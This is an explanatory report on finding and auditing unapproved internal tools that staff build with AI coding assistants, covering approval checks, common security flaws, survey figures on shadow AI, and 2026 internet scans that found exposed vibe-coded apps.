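# Auditing AI-generated internal tools that organizations never formally approved

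## What an unsanctioned internal tool is and what approval would have checked

An unsanctioned tool is software that people use for an organization's work without approval from anyone authorized to give it. Office staff have made such tools in spreadsheets for decades. They can now also use coding assistants, which are AI products that write or change software from instructions in ordinary language. With one of these, a person who has never programmed can build a working web application in an afternoon. Auditing such a tool means finding it, then establishing whether it is safe and works correctly, usually without the design documents and test records an auditor would normally start with.

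In an invented example, a salesperson at a kitchen equipment supplier wants to see which contracts are coming up for renewal. She has been waiting since spring for a report from IT. So she exports the customer list from the company's sales system, with names, phone numbers, contract values, renewal dates and discounts, and uploads it to a coding assistant through her personal account. The assistant writes a web page and a database to hold the list, and the platform puts both online. She looks over the charts, asks for different colours and sends the link to eleven colleagues, who open it every Monday. Nobody in IT or security has heard of the tool.

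In TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*, the engineer Krti Tallam describes a similar tool, a composite of cases seen more than once. It was a small internal dashboard, fed by an extract from a customer database, that went online through the platform's default setting with no sign-in.

### Shadow IT, end-user computing and vibe coding

Shadow IT is technology that people use inside an organization without the knowledge or approval of its IT department. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre defines it as "unknown assets" in *Shadow IT* (2023) and says the problem is not knowing how much risk these assets carry: "There might not be a risk, there might be a critical risk." The agency adds that staff seldom mean any harm. Usually the approved tools lack something staff need, or the process for requesting it is slow, as it was for the salesperson.

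Auditors and bank regulators use an older name, end-user computing, for spreadsheets and programs that business staff build outside IT. US bank regulators issued a joint paper on its risks in January 1988, according to a handbook summary from their coordinating council (FFIEC, 2010). Hill and Barnes (2011), in *End-User Computing Applications*, quote a textbook that defines it as an information system that users develop themselves, often starting from data in a corporate database. Their examples include websites as well as spreadsheets, so the dashboard is a fairly traditional case of end-user computing.

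End-user computing and shadow IT overlap but are not the same. A spreadsheet that the finance director has signed off is end-user computing but not shadow IT, and an unapproved messaging app is shadow IT that nobody in the company built. Definitions also vary. *EUC, EULA and Shadow IT* (2024), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, applies "shadow IT" to systems that users outside the IT function develop and manage, which is close to what others call end-user computing.

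Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no inspection. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025. Six weeks later, the software developer Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying it to any code written with AI help. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as generating and restructuring whole systems through conversation, as opposed to accepting an AI's completion of a line or two. The narrower definition, based on how little the code was inspected, is more useful to an auditor because it settles whether anyone has read the code. However, it has become harder to infer whether the code was read from who built the tool. By May 2026, Willison (2026) reported with some dismay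 that vibe coding and the careful, professional use of AI had started to converge in his own work.

What has changed since the NCSC wrote its guidance is the kind of thing that goes unapproved. The examples from 2023 are nearly all products that somebody else made: messaging services, cloud storage, planning software, smart doorbells. Home-made software appears only at the edges, as code in unmanaged repositories and as developers' test environments. By December 2026 Slater-Robins (2026), in *The new shadow IT*, was describing staff who build their own applications and may bypass security and approval on the way. (How many do so is a matter for surveys.)

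The change matters because an adopted product comes with a vendor. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* (2026) points out that companies that subscribe to online software leave infrastructure, maintenance and security to the supplier. An employee who signed up for an unapproved planning service took on risk, but also got a team whose job was to fix the service's flaws. The dashboard has a hosting company that keeps the server running, but nobody is responsible for fixing its code.

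### What the dashboard missed

Approval differs from one organization to the next. The Farm Credit Administration, a US regulator of agricultural lenders, sets a minimum for formal development in its *FCA Essential Practices for Information Technology*: planning, requirements, design, development, testing, and then implementation and support. The process also includes the reviews that Erik Avakian, formerly Pennsylvania's chief information security officer, listed for TechTarget: governance, procurement, architecture, security and change management. The dashboard would have gained seven things from this process.

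With approval, the dashboard would have been listed in an inventory. NCSC's *Asset management* calls accurate records of this kind the foundation for most other areas of cyber security. If the hosting platform announces a flaw next year, for example, the company can check only the tools it knows it has there. The dashboard runs on the platform's servers under the platform's own web address, so the company's usual discovery tools don't detect it.

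Approval would also have given the tool two named owners. Richard Mann, who has spent over 25 years repairing staff-built tools at banks and insurers, recommends in *Reducing business risk when your users create solutions* that a firm record a business owner and a technical owner for each tool. The salesperson could count as the business owner, but there is no technical owner, and when she leaves, the company will lose access to the account that controls the database.

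An approval process would have decided which data the tool may use. A renewals chart needs a customer name, a date and a contract value. It doesn't need the phone numbers or discounts that were also in the export. Uploading the export is a separate problem. According to IT Pro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* (2026), the NCSC warns that a consumer AI service may store company information, or use it to improve the service, unless specific privacy controls are in place. This can happen before any code is written, and fixing the dashboard later doesn't reverse it.

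The next check covers access rules, which set who may see which records and who may change them. The salesperson never stated any. Waseem and colleagues observed from their own projects that requirements generated in vibe coding often omit security, and that the models then build only from the requirements they are given. An assistant may add a sign-in page unprompted, but it can't infer that regional staff at this company must not see each other's discounts.

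In a code review, someone other than the author reads the program before it goes into use, often with help from conventional static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Not even the dashboard's nominal author had read its code, and she could not have understood it if she had.

She did test the dashboard, in a way, when she looked over the charts. A formal test would have tried unauthorized users and invalid input as well as authorized users and valid input, and would have compared the dashboard's totals with those in the sales system.

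Maintenance is the step whose absence takes longest to notice. If she asks for one more chart in March, the assistant may also rewrite parts of the program unrelated to charts. Waseem and colleagues had this happen with one component of a larger system. The regenerated component used a different method of authentication (the check that users are who they claim to be), and the components that depended on it began to refuse requests. They noticed the change because things stopped working, but a change that lets in people who should be kept out breaks nothing that a user would see.

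Approval does not guarantee that a tool is sound, and not every small tool needs all seven steps. Mann reports that some managers do not apply the controls their own policies require, and calls the general lack of controls at firms he has worked for "astonishing". Waseem and colleagues consider internal tools one of the better uses of vibe coding, despite the defects they list. The same dashboard would hardly justify a security review if it held lunch orders. But someone has to know what data a tool holds before deciding that it needs no review, and nobody at the salesperson's company was in a position to decide.

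### Four questions for an audit

An auditor cannot examine an unapproved tool, such as a dashboard, without first learning that it exists. Auditors can discover such tools by asking staff, reading expense claims or searching hosting platforms, but not by reading code.

To judge whether the code is sound, the auditor needs to examine the program itself for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, change or do things they should not be able to.

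Whether the tool is configured and shared safely is a separate question from whether its code is sound, because a platform setting can leave the database open to the public even when the program has no faults. Restricting access also limits the damage a badly written dashboard can do, for example if only twelve people can reach it. Answering the question depends largely on checking the live settings and finding out where the link has been shared. Tom Levi, a security executive at CYE, told TechTarget that employees may share a link without realizing that others can forward it.

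Security checks don't test whether the tool computes the right answer. Suppose the sales system exports one row per delivery address. A hotel group with six kitchens then appears six times, each time with the full value of its $200,000 contract, and the dashboard adds up the rows and shows $1.2 million. The sales forecast is wrong even though there is no attacker or vulnerability. Mann describes a fund management company whose key model only its developer understood. When Mann took the model apart, he found that its results were wrong, which may have affected what the firm had reported to its regulator. His minimum checks for critical tools address this kind of failure by confirming that the data loaded match the source, that the column headings have not changed, and that each field holds the right type of data.

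### The flaws that recur

Broken access control means that the software fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or do something. On the dashboard, each customer's page might have an address ending in a number. If a colleague changes the number and opens the page of a customer outside his region, the program may have checked that he signed in, but not whether he was allowed to see that record.

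Injection occurs when a program mixes what a user types with its own commands. The dashboard's search box should treat every entry as text to look for. If the program instead pastes the entry straight into a database command, a carefully worded entry can become part of that command. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands. In a related flaw, cross-site scripting, text that one person enters runs as code in another person's browser.

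Weak sign-in means no password, one password for the whole team, or a check that visitors can bypass. Secrets left in code are passwords or access keys written into the program. They do the most harm in the part of a web application that every visitor's browser downloads, because anyone can copy them from there. Tallam's composite dashboard had its key in that part.

Two public lists give these flaws their standard names. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, ranks ten broad categories of risk to web applications. The current edition, OWASP (2025), puts broken access control first, security misconfiguration second, injection fifth and authentication failures seventh. The contributed data cover more than 2.8 million applications, of which on average 3.73% had at least one access-control flaw. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but rank fourth because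 OWASP also weighs how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much harm follows. The percentages are probably a poor guide to how common access-control flaws are, because OWASP acknowledges that its data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically, and an automated test has no information about which salesperson should see which discount.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is much finer. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* (2026) contains 956 types of weakness. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a weakness, which is a kind of mistake, from a vulnerability, which is a specific case of one. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier.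 Hard-coded credentials, the formal name for secrets left in code, fell from 22nd to 35th, which put them on the list of near misses that MITRE (2025) published alongside the Top 25. That fall is weak evidence about tools like the dashboard, because the ranking draws on 39,080 public vulnerability records published between June 2024 and June 2025 (methodology, MITRE, 2025), and nobody files such a record for a program with twelve users.

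### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well an auditor finds such flaws. Recall is the share of real flaws that the auditor finds, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. The auditor can be a person, a static analysis tool or an LLM auditor, which is a large language model asked to find flaws in code, either alone or as an agent with tools.

Suppose the dashboard's code contains 10 vulnerabilities and an auditor reports 12, of which 6 are real and 6 are false alarms. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%. If a more cautious auditor reports only 2, both real, precision rises to 100% but recall drops to 20%, so either figure alone can make an auditor look better than they are. Flaws missed because of low recall stay in the code while everyone believes they are gone. With low precision, the salesperson gets a list of 12 problems,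 half of them false, and can't tell which are real.

A raw count of reported flaws gives neither precision nor recall. When Waseem and colleagues ran a security scanner over seven vibe-coded prototypes, it flagged 970 issues, but estimating how many were real flaws would require knowing the scanner's precision. Recall is harder to measure because someone must already know every flaw in the code. Researchers get around this by planting flaws or by using old code whose flaws others have since documented. Nobody has a complete list of flaws for a dashboard in daily use, so when an auditor reports nothing, the program may be safe or the auditor may have missed every flaw in it.

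## Surveys of how often employees build software without approval

Without approval, the salesperson used a coding assistant through a personal account and built a dashboard for her team. Surveys of "shadow AI", a loose name for AI that people use at work without their employer's approval, nearly always cover accounts like hers. Very few cover tools like her dashboard, and most of those that do come from companies that sell products for building or securing such tools.

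### People who say they built something

Retool, which sells a platform for building internal software, has come closest to asking how often employees build software without approval. In late 2025 it surveyed 817 "builders", some of them its own customers. McKeon reports for the company in *The build vs. buy shift* that 60% had built something outside IT oversight in the past year, and that 25% did so frequently. The survey also found that 35% of teams had replaced functions of at least one purchased online product with their own tool. That figure doesn't measure unapproved building, since an IT department can commission a replacement itself.

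Of the 60% of respondents who had gone around IT, 53% had made internal tools or apps, 53% automated workflows and 51% dashboards, and many had made more than one kind. About 32% of the whole sample had therefore built an internal tool or app outside IT (53% of 60%). An automated workflow can be as small as a rule that copies new orders into a spreadsheet. Some of this building may not have involved AI. In a separate question, 51% of respondents said they had used AI to build software that their teams now use. Of those, 31% had prompted an AI to produce complete applications, while 72% had it write pieces of code that they fitted into larger projects. So only about 16% of the sample had shipped software and also used AI to write whole apps, and some of those apps presumably had approval.

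The choice of respondents almost certainly pushes the 60% up, because people who had never built anything had little chance of being in a sample of builders. Software engineers and developers made up 36% of respondents and IT staff another 6%, while marketing and sales operations together made up 6%. Across all roles, 64% were senior managers or above. An engineer who writes a script without telling the IT department may only be doing her job, and a director may have the authority to approve a tool for his own department. Both could count towards the 60% without having made an unsanctioned tool.

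*Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a survey by Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to small businesses. Pax8 asked 1,150 business leaders in the US, Britain, Germany and Sweden about their firms rather than about individual employees. Of the businesses that use AI, 67% had built at least one AI solution that was in regular use, and 35% had discovered tools, workflows or agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) running without official approval in the previous six months. These figures don't show how many firms found unapproved software built by their own staff, because the 35% could include firms that found only other unapproved tools, such as an employee's chatbot subscription.

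Surveys that count firms also produce much higher figures than surveys that count employees. If one employee in a hundred had built an unapproved tool, and these employees were spread randomly across firms, about 63% of firms with 100 staff would have at least one. A headline that most companies have such tools can therefore be true even if very few of their employees have built one.

How much shadow AI firms discover also depends on whether they look for it. In the Pax8 survey, Sweden had the highest rate of discovered shadow AI, at 55%, and the highest rate of formal, documented review of AI built in-house, at 45%. In Britain the rates were 24% and 23%. Swedish firms also build more than British ones, so there may be more to find, but some of the gap could come from British firms not checking. Tools that lack formal review may still have been approved. In the US, 36% of the firms that build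 had formal review, and another 41% reviewed consistently without documenting it.

### What most "shadow AI" figures count

The figure most often used as a proxy for how often employees build software without approval comes from Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm. Between March and May 2025, it surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia/Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 69% of organizations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public generative AI. This figure combines suspicion with evidence and measures only AI use, not software building, so an organization could be included because an employee asked a banned chatbot to shorten an email.

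Surveys of employees also suggest that unapproved AI use is common, though none of the three figures here measures how many people built anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI on company computers, cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, by the identity company Okta, reports that 52% use AI tools without approval. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. The range from 44% to about 66% is unsurprising because breaking a policy, using a tool without approval and using a banned tool are different things.

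Some surveys cover professional developers. Communications of the ACM's *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI* cites a report by the consultancy Capgemini in which 46% of software developers used generative AI and 63% of those used it unofficially, or about 29% of all developers. These developers are using an unapproved assistant, but the code it writes may go through the usual review and into an approved product. By contrast, if the salesperson's company had bought her a licence for the coding assistant, the assistant would be approved but her dashboard still would not be.

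That article uses the term "shadow AI" for the developers and, within three paragraphs, for AI products and employees as well. The security firm Prompt Security found that organizations use an average of 67 AI tools, 90% of them without IT's approval, and a Telus Digital survey found that 68% of enterprise employees reach public AI assistants through personal accounts. The Purple Book Community, a group of security leaders, combines categories in a single statistic. In its survey of more than 650 security leaders, 59% of enterprises had confirmed or suspected shadow AI, which the group interprets as employees either using unsanctioned tools or deploying AI agents outside monitoring, so readers can't tell how common each is. Cycode (2025), a software security company, reported that all the organizations in its study had AI-generated code and that 81% lacked visibility into AI use. Both figures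 mostly describe professional software development, though they are easy to mistake for evidence of unapproved apps.

*The “builder” boom breaking security*, by Vanta, which sells security compliance software, analyses customer account data from February 2024 to April 2026 rather than survey responses. Across more than 16,000 customers, "builder" job titles grew 311% in a year, and the title "GTM engineer" (a technical role in sales and marketing) grew 1,329%. Vanta doesn't give the starting numbers, which could have been very small. Job titles are also weak evidence of unapproved work, because an employer who gives someone a title like "legal engineer" has presumably approved some engineering.

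Vanta separately reports that 70% of companies have shadow AI, meaning AI products that did not come through procurement. Account data of this kind have an advantage over surveys because they don't depend on employees admitting to unapproved use. But Vanta acknowledges that home-made automations and AI agents "sit below the vendor layer" and never enter a security review queue. Its count of vendors might include the platform that hosts the salesperson's dashboard, but it would not show that the dashboard exists or what data it holds.

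*AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports on a survey paid for by Appian, which makes process automation software. From 21 to 30 October 2026, Appian's research firm surveyed 200 senior AI decision-makers and IT leaders at large British businesses. Of these, 79% said they spent at least a tenth of their innovation budget on developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing isolated applications, which Appian calls "aloneware" in its announcement, *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026). The figure relies on budget estimates from memory, and Business Quarter notes that Appian has a commercial interest because it sells the integrated alternative. Isolated applications can also have full approval, so the survey may help estimate what these tools cost but not how many are unsanctioned.

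### What managers can see

Nokod, which sells security for applications built by business staff, surveyed 200 chief information security officers. Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026) reported in April that security teams see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users build. The figure does concern building, but security chiefs can't calculate the share they see without knowing how many tools they don't see. It is best read as an average of their guesses.

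The guesses could be wrong in either direction. Nokod benefits if the invisible share looks large, which may have influenced its questions, and the announcement does not print them. The chiefs may also be thinking mainly of the platforms Nokod names, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Power Automate. Companies normally buy these themselves, so the IT department knows the platform exists even when it has no list of what staff have made on it. If the guesses leave out dashboards that staff made through personal accounts on outside services, the true share that security teams see would be lower than 44%.

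Retool ran another survey in May 2026, of 307 chief technology, information and security officers. *State of AI Governance* found that 5% were very confident that they had full visibility into all internal tools, 52% were somewhat confident and 43% were not confident. One chief technology officer described a case very close to the salesperson's, in which team members had put live company data into tools they built on Lovable, a platform that makes apps from written prompts.

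These answers seem hard to reconcile with Okta's. Of 292 executives and vice presidents that Okta surveyed, 90% were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. The Purple Book Community also found that 90% of enterprises claim visibility into their AI use. The difference is partly that these two surveys asked about AI that the company uses, while Retool asked about tools that the company runs. Retool's headline figure also counted only respondents who were "very confident" of "full" visibility. Including those who were somewhat confident brings it to 57%. Because the results depend so much on wording, none of the three percentages is a good measure of what managers know.

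Okta's confident executives may be mistaken, since half the employees in the same research admitted to unapproved use. The Purple Book Community treats the gap between its 90% and 59% figures as evidence of blind spots. The gap could equally be evidence that companies can see how AI is being used, because a company that monitors its AI use is more likely to find the unapproved part.

Many managers can't tell whether AI-generated internal tools have caused harm. Retool asked how often such a tool had caused a production incident, meaning a failure in systems that the business was using. At least one incident in the past year was reported by 22%. (The report also gives 19%, probably because that figure leaves out the 3% who had recurring incidents.) Another 51% chose "not to my knowledge, but I can't say for certain". Only 19% had monitoring that let them rule an incident out. The question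 covered both approved and unapproved tools, and managers probably know less about the unapproved ones.

### Why staff go around IT, and what they gain

Retool asked people who had built software outside IT oversight why they did so, and 488 answered. The largest group, 31%, said they could build faster than IT. Another 18% said IT's process was too slow and 10% said IT lacked capacity, so about 59% gave a reason related to time. Most of the rest cited poor fit, with 25% finding existing online products insufficient and 10% saying official tools did not connect with one another. The NCSC gave the same two reasons, time and poor fit, for older shadow IT.

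In all five reasons, the fault lies with IT or its products, which is how most people would prefer to explain bypassing a rule. The five don't include not knowing that approval was necessary, which may well be common among people who have never worked in software. A security chief at a large company told Retool that tools which take minutes to build "don't look like 'systems' to the people building them". The salesperson, for example, would probably describe hers as a web page with some charts.

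The case for such tools is strongest when the job is small and the person who needs it done understands it best. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian-speaking primary school teacher, one of the paper's co-authors, who built an app for managing school trips, a problem she shared with her colleagues. She had learned how to do this from an online course and worked in Romanian throughout, from the specification to the app's screens. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without expert help. Most IT departments would take a long time to get to a job like this, and few software companies would find it worth selling a product for.

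In Retool's builder survey, 49% of those who had built software that their teams use said it saved six or more hours a week. These estimates come from the people who built the tools, who tend to be generous about their own work, and they leave out the hours that others later spend on repairs. In Appian's survey, 71% said that AI-assisted applications were faster to build but took longer to bring into production. *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) adds that 96% expected such software to increase technical debt, the extra work left by building in haste. Both surveys could be right if the team that builds a tool saves time and the department that inherits it does the extra work.

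Academic researchers have begun to study the builders themselves, usually by recruiting people who already vibe code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 of them, divided into non-coders, novices and professional developers. Accessibility was the strongest motive for non-developers, while novices stressed learning and experimentation. Professionals used vibe coding more often for work, so a survey of "builders" at work will tend to draw many people who can already program. The three groups had broadly similar views of the quality of the code, even though they differed in their ability to judge it, so a non-coder's satisfaction with a tool is poor evidence that the tool is sound.

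*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) is based on hour-long interviews with 22 people who had used AI coding tools for professional work or substantial side projects. Some of them, mainly founders and designers who also develop, had made app prototypes and complete sequences of screens. Fawzy and colleagues' review, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), collected 518 first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, videos and similar practitioner sources. Many of these people skipped testing, used the AI's output unchanged or handed the checking back to the AI. Retool's survey results were more reassuring, with 44% of builders saying they tested AI-written code thoroughly and only 8% saying they used it immediately without changes. However, Retool's sample included more professionals, and respondents decided for themselves what "thoroughly" meant. The online accounts are also biased, since people are more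 likely to write about disasters and triumphs than about ordinary work.

None of these studies can show how common the practice is. Anyone who had not vibe coded was outside them from the start.

### How common the tools may be

Few people volunteer that they have broken a rule. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a study of 48,000 people in which 61% avoided revealing when they had used AI. A 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Building a tool with customer data is harder to excuse than using a chatbot, so an employer's survey of its own staff would probably seriously undercount such tools. Retool's survey should have less of this problem because the company celebrates building, and respondents may even have been pleased to say yes.

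Of these surveys, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found the least unapproved building. In interviews, staff at 27 critical infrastructure organizations consistently described informal chatbot use as widespread but reported no evidence of unapproved AI agents. Employees may still have built simpler tools, such as dashboards, and participants could report only what they had noticed. Organizations that run essential services may also have stricter controls than other businesses. Still, the interviews suggest that unapproved use of AI can be widespread even where employees build few unapproved agents.

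Among people who already build software at work, Retool's results suggest that the share who go around IT is between about a third, counting only internal tools and apps, and 60%, counting every workflow and script. No survey supports a figure for employees in general, because the share who build anything at all is unknown. If one in ten does and 60% of those go around IT, the rate is 6%, and if one in four does, it is 15%. Both rates are probably too high, because Retool's respondents were unusually keen. Pax8's results for firms range from 19% of AI-using small businesses in Germany to 55% in Sweden, but they count only what the firms discovered, and they include tools that nobody on the staff built.

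A better survey would sample employees at random, including those who have never used a coding assistant, and would open with a question that doesn't mention rules: "In the past 12 months, have you made software, or had an AI make it, that at least one colleague has used for work?" Examples such as a dashboard, a database or an automation would help people like the salesperson see that the question applies to them. Respondents who answer yes would then report who, if anyone, agreed to the software's use, whether an AI wrote most of it, what data it holds and whether anyone still uses it.

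Some people would still hide the answer. Survey researchers can use a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to admit to anything in particular. Half the respondents see four ordinary statements about work and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I have built software that my colleagues use, without asking for approval." If the average count is 1.5 in the first group and 1.6 in the second, about 10% of employees have built such a tool. A precise estimate requires thousands of respondents, many more than the 200 or 300 executives who supplied most of the figures on what managers can see.

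## Exposed tools found on the open internet and reported breaches

Internet scans avoid the main weakness of surveys because they don't rely on people to admit anything. A security firm collects the web addresses of apps on an AI building platform, opens each one as a stranger would and records what appears. A scan can therefore count the salesperson's dashboard if it has no sign-in. Three firms published large scans of this kind in 2026, and all three found internal company data that anyone with a browser could read. The firms also sell protection against such exposure, so it matters exactly what they counted.

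### Three scans and what they counted

In May, the Israeli firm Red Access reported about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. News accounts disagree about how many held sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) and Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) both put the number with sensitive corporate data at about 5,000. Susan Hill's *A scan of 380,000 vibe-coded apps found thousands with no authentication* instead reports 5,000 apps with no sign-in, about 40% of which held sensitive data.

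Red Access's own report, *The Shadow Builders*, supports neither version. According to the summary in The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. TechTarget reads the report the same way. On this reading, about 0.5% of all the assets Red Access found held sensitive data, compared with the 1.3% that the Axios figure implies.

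The 0.5% is low partly because the 380,000 include anything people put online with these tools, for work or not. The 40% may be too high because researchers have to judge from the outside whether an app looks corporate, and a customer list with a company's name on it is one of the best clues they could have. An app without such data is easier to mistake for a hobby project and leave out of the 5,000.

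Axios checked some of the apps itself. One belonged to a shipping company and showed which vessels were going to which ports. Checks like this confirm that the exposed apps exist but don't establish how many there are.

The scan Claroc published in November covers a single platform, Grok, and has fuller numbers. Grok is the AI assistant of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and since 28 July 2026 it has been able to build an app from a typed description and publish it from the same chat. The apps Claroc found were therefore at most about fifteen weeks old. Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026) breaks down the count. Claroc collected 43,601 addresses and tried 43,551, of which 37,571 still led to a live app. Of the live apps, 1,993 showed a sign-in request and the other 35,578 (94.7%) opened without one.

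Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, which their makers presumably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that about one in ten, or some 3,600 apps, held internal business data or personal data. It rated the contents of about 2%, or roughly 700 apps, as high or critical in severity. Another estimate, that 650 to 800 apps held private data, is extrapolated from a sample, as KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) points out. The total of 35,578 open apps is a count, but the figures that matter most to an employer are estimates that depend on how Claroc screened the apps and what it considered severe.

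The individual finds are easier to assess. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) lists a hospital group's searchable directory of more than 3,500 employees, an intensive care briefing on one patient, a fire department's live shift board and a contractor's timesheet. The timesheet's code contained 18 passwords in plain text and sent them to every visitor's browser.

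Staff at SpaceXSI and at the social network X made 24 of the exposed apps. Claroc also identified 30 other organizations whose internal data were exposed, 26 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Researchers recognize a large company's name more readily than a small one's, so these figures aren't evidence that large employers are more likely to expose data.

Later in November, the firm Pluto Security scanned ChatGPT Sites, an OpenAI feature that writes a web app from a few prompts and puts it online. *Your Entire CRM Is Exposed Within One Google Search* (Melzer, 2026) reports that the firm found 16,666 sites in ten minutes using free tools. Of these, 12,830 (77%) served their page to anyone, and the other 3,836 asked for a sign-in or no longer served a page.

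Pluto's staff then confirmed by hand that sites were exposing the data of 27 organizations. Further checking could only raise that number. A Fortune 500 company's sales dashboard listed 207 prospective customers. A freight forwarder's site held 1,185 customer quotes going back to 2023, along with a map of where the company kept its files. A residential park had put online the phone numbers, birthdays and wedding anniversaries of 425 residents.

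Another of the 27 was a European retail chain whose unannounced store closures were listed by name in a sensor supplier's sales pitch. An audit of every tool built by the retailer's own employees would not have found the list.

### What the platforms preselect

A Grok app stays private until its creator clicks Publish. The next screen offers three settings: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In the paid account that Claroc used, "Anyone with the link" was the default. Somebody in a hurry to show colleagues a dashboard would probably leave it unchanged, and the wording sounds more like sharing a link with a few people than publishing the app.

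People who never received such a link can still find it. When someone opens an app, their computer looks up its address, and some companies keep searchable records of these lookups. Grok suggests a name of four random words for each app, which makes the address hard to guess, but this does not protect the app once the address appears in those records.

SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several steps and that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc answered that extra clicks protect nobody if the last screen already has the open setting selected. These descriptions can both be accurate, and Claroc's objection is stronger for first-time builders, who have little reason to question a setting the platform chose. But SpaceXSI's reply makes it less certain how much the default explains. If staff accounts do start private, the people behind the 24 exposed staff apps changed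 the setting themselves, used other accounts, or published before the private default for staff was introduced.

ChatGPT's builder, by contrast, keeps new apps private by default. When Claroc's researchers shared a test app there, access was set to "Only me" until they changed it. Melzer likewise found that a new site is visible only to its owner and the administrators of the owner's workspace. On Enterprise plans, an administrator must also enable the feature and public publishing before anyone can open a site to the internet. Even so, 77% of the sites Pluto found were open.

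Melzer attributes this to builders thinking about their audience rather than the risk. Someone who needs a client to open a dashboard picks the public setting because it works immediately. OpenAI offers narrower settings, including named people, the whole workspace and invited outside viewers, but builders then have to know in advance who needs access and may have to help a client who can't get in. A private default means builders must take a deliberate step to make a tool public, but it can't make restricted access as convenient as public access.

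Most of the difference between Claroc's 94.7% for Grok and Pluto's 77% for ChatGPT comes from how the two firms counted dead addresses. Claroc left them out of its denominator, while Pluto kept sites that no longer served a page in its own. If Claroc's denominator included them, its figure would be 82% (35,578 of 43,551), five points above Pluto's. Those five points can't be attributed to the platforms' different defaults, because the two firms found their sites in different ways. A fair test would compare apps published on one platform before and after it changed its default, which would require the platform's own records.

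The platforms have also responded differently to reports of exposure. Claroc wrote to SpaceXSI on 8 and 9 November, at the company's published address for security reports, and released its findings on 10 November. SpaceXSI had not replied by then, although it did give a journalist a statement. It took down the 24 apps made by its own staff and by staff at X, but not those of other users. Claroc began writing to the affected organizations itself. By 12 November there was no public sign that SpaceXSI had changed the default.

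Meta went further in October, after Claroc found the addresses of about 6,800 shared conversations from Meta's assistant Muse in public lookup records. According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), the company suspended the sharing feature, and 40 pages that had previously opened stopped opening. These were mostly shared chats rather than working tools, so switching everything off was easier. Suspending every Grok app would also have shut down the fire department's shift board, possibly in the middle of a shift.

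### Why 77% of the sites found is not 77% of all sites

Pluto looked for ChatGPT Sites in web archives, public code repositories, search engines and collections of crawled pages. Links usually end up in these places because someone posted them publicly or a crawler found them. A site that only its owner opens is unlikely to appear there, so the search favours open sites.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people have made 100,000 sites, of which 10,000 are open. Half of the open sites (5,000) and one in sixty of the 90,000 private sites (1,500) leave a public trace. A researcher who finds every trace has a sample of 6,500 sites, and 77% of them are open, compared with 10% of all sites.

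Now suppose that 50,000 of the 100,000 sites are open, and that a tenth of these leave a trace, along with 3% of the private ones. The researcher again finds 5,000 open sites and 1,500 private ones. Open sites still make up 77% of those found, but their true share is 50%. Because the search results are the same in both situations, the researcher would need to know how often each kind of site leaves a trace, or OpenAI would have to publish how many sites exist and how many are open.

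Claroc's way of finding Grok apps probably skews the sample less, since even an app's owner triggers an address lookup by opening it. But an app that one person opened twice is less likely to appear in the lookup records than a dashboard that many colleagues open every week from different places. Apps that nobody published would also be missing. Popular AI notes that the total number of Grok projects is unknown, so the 94.7% applies only to the live apps that Claroc found.

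Smaller scans have used narrower samples. Escape's *Methodology* describes how the security firm gathered more than 4,000 apps made with Lovable, about 449 from Create.xyz and about 159 from Base44. It found some through a search engine that indexes internet-connected systems and others in posts on two Reddit forums for users of these platforms. People post their apps in such forums to get customers, praise or help. The salesperson wants none of these, so she would have no reason to post hers. Escape also removed apps that were only landing pages, which Claroc left in, so the two scans' percentages can't be compared directly.

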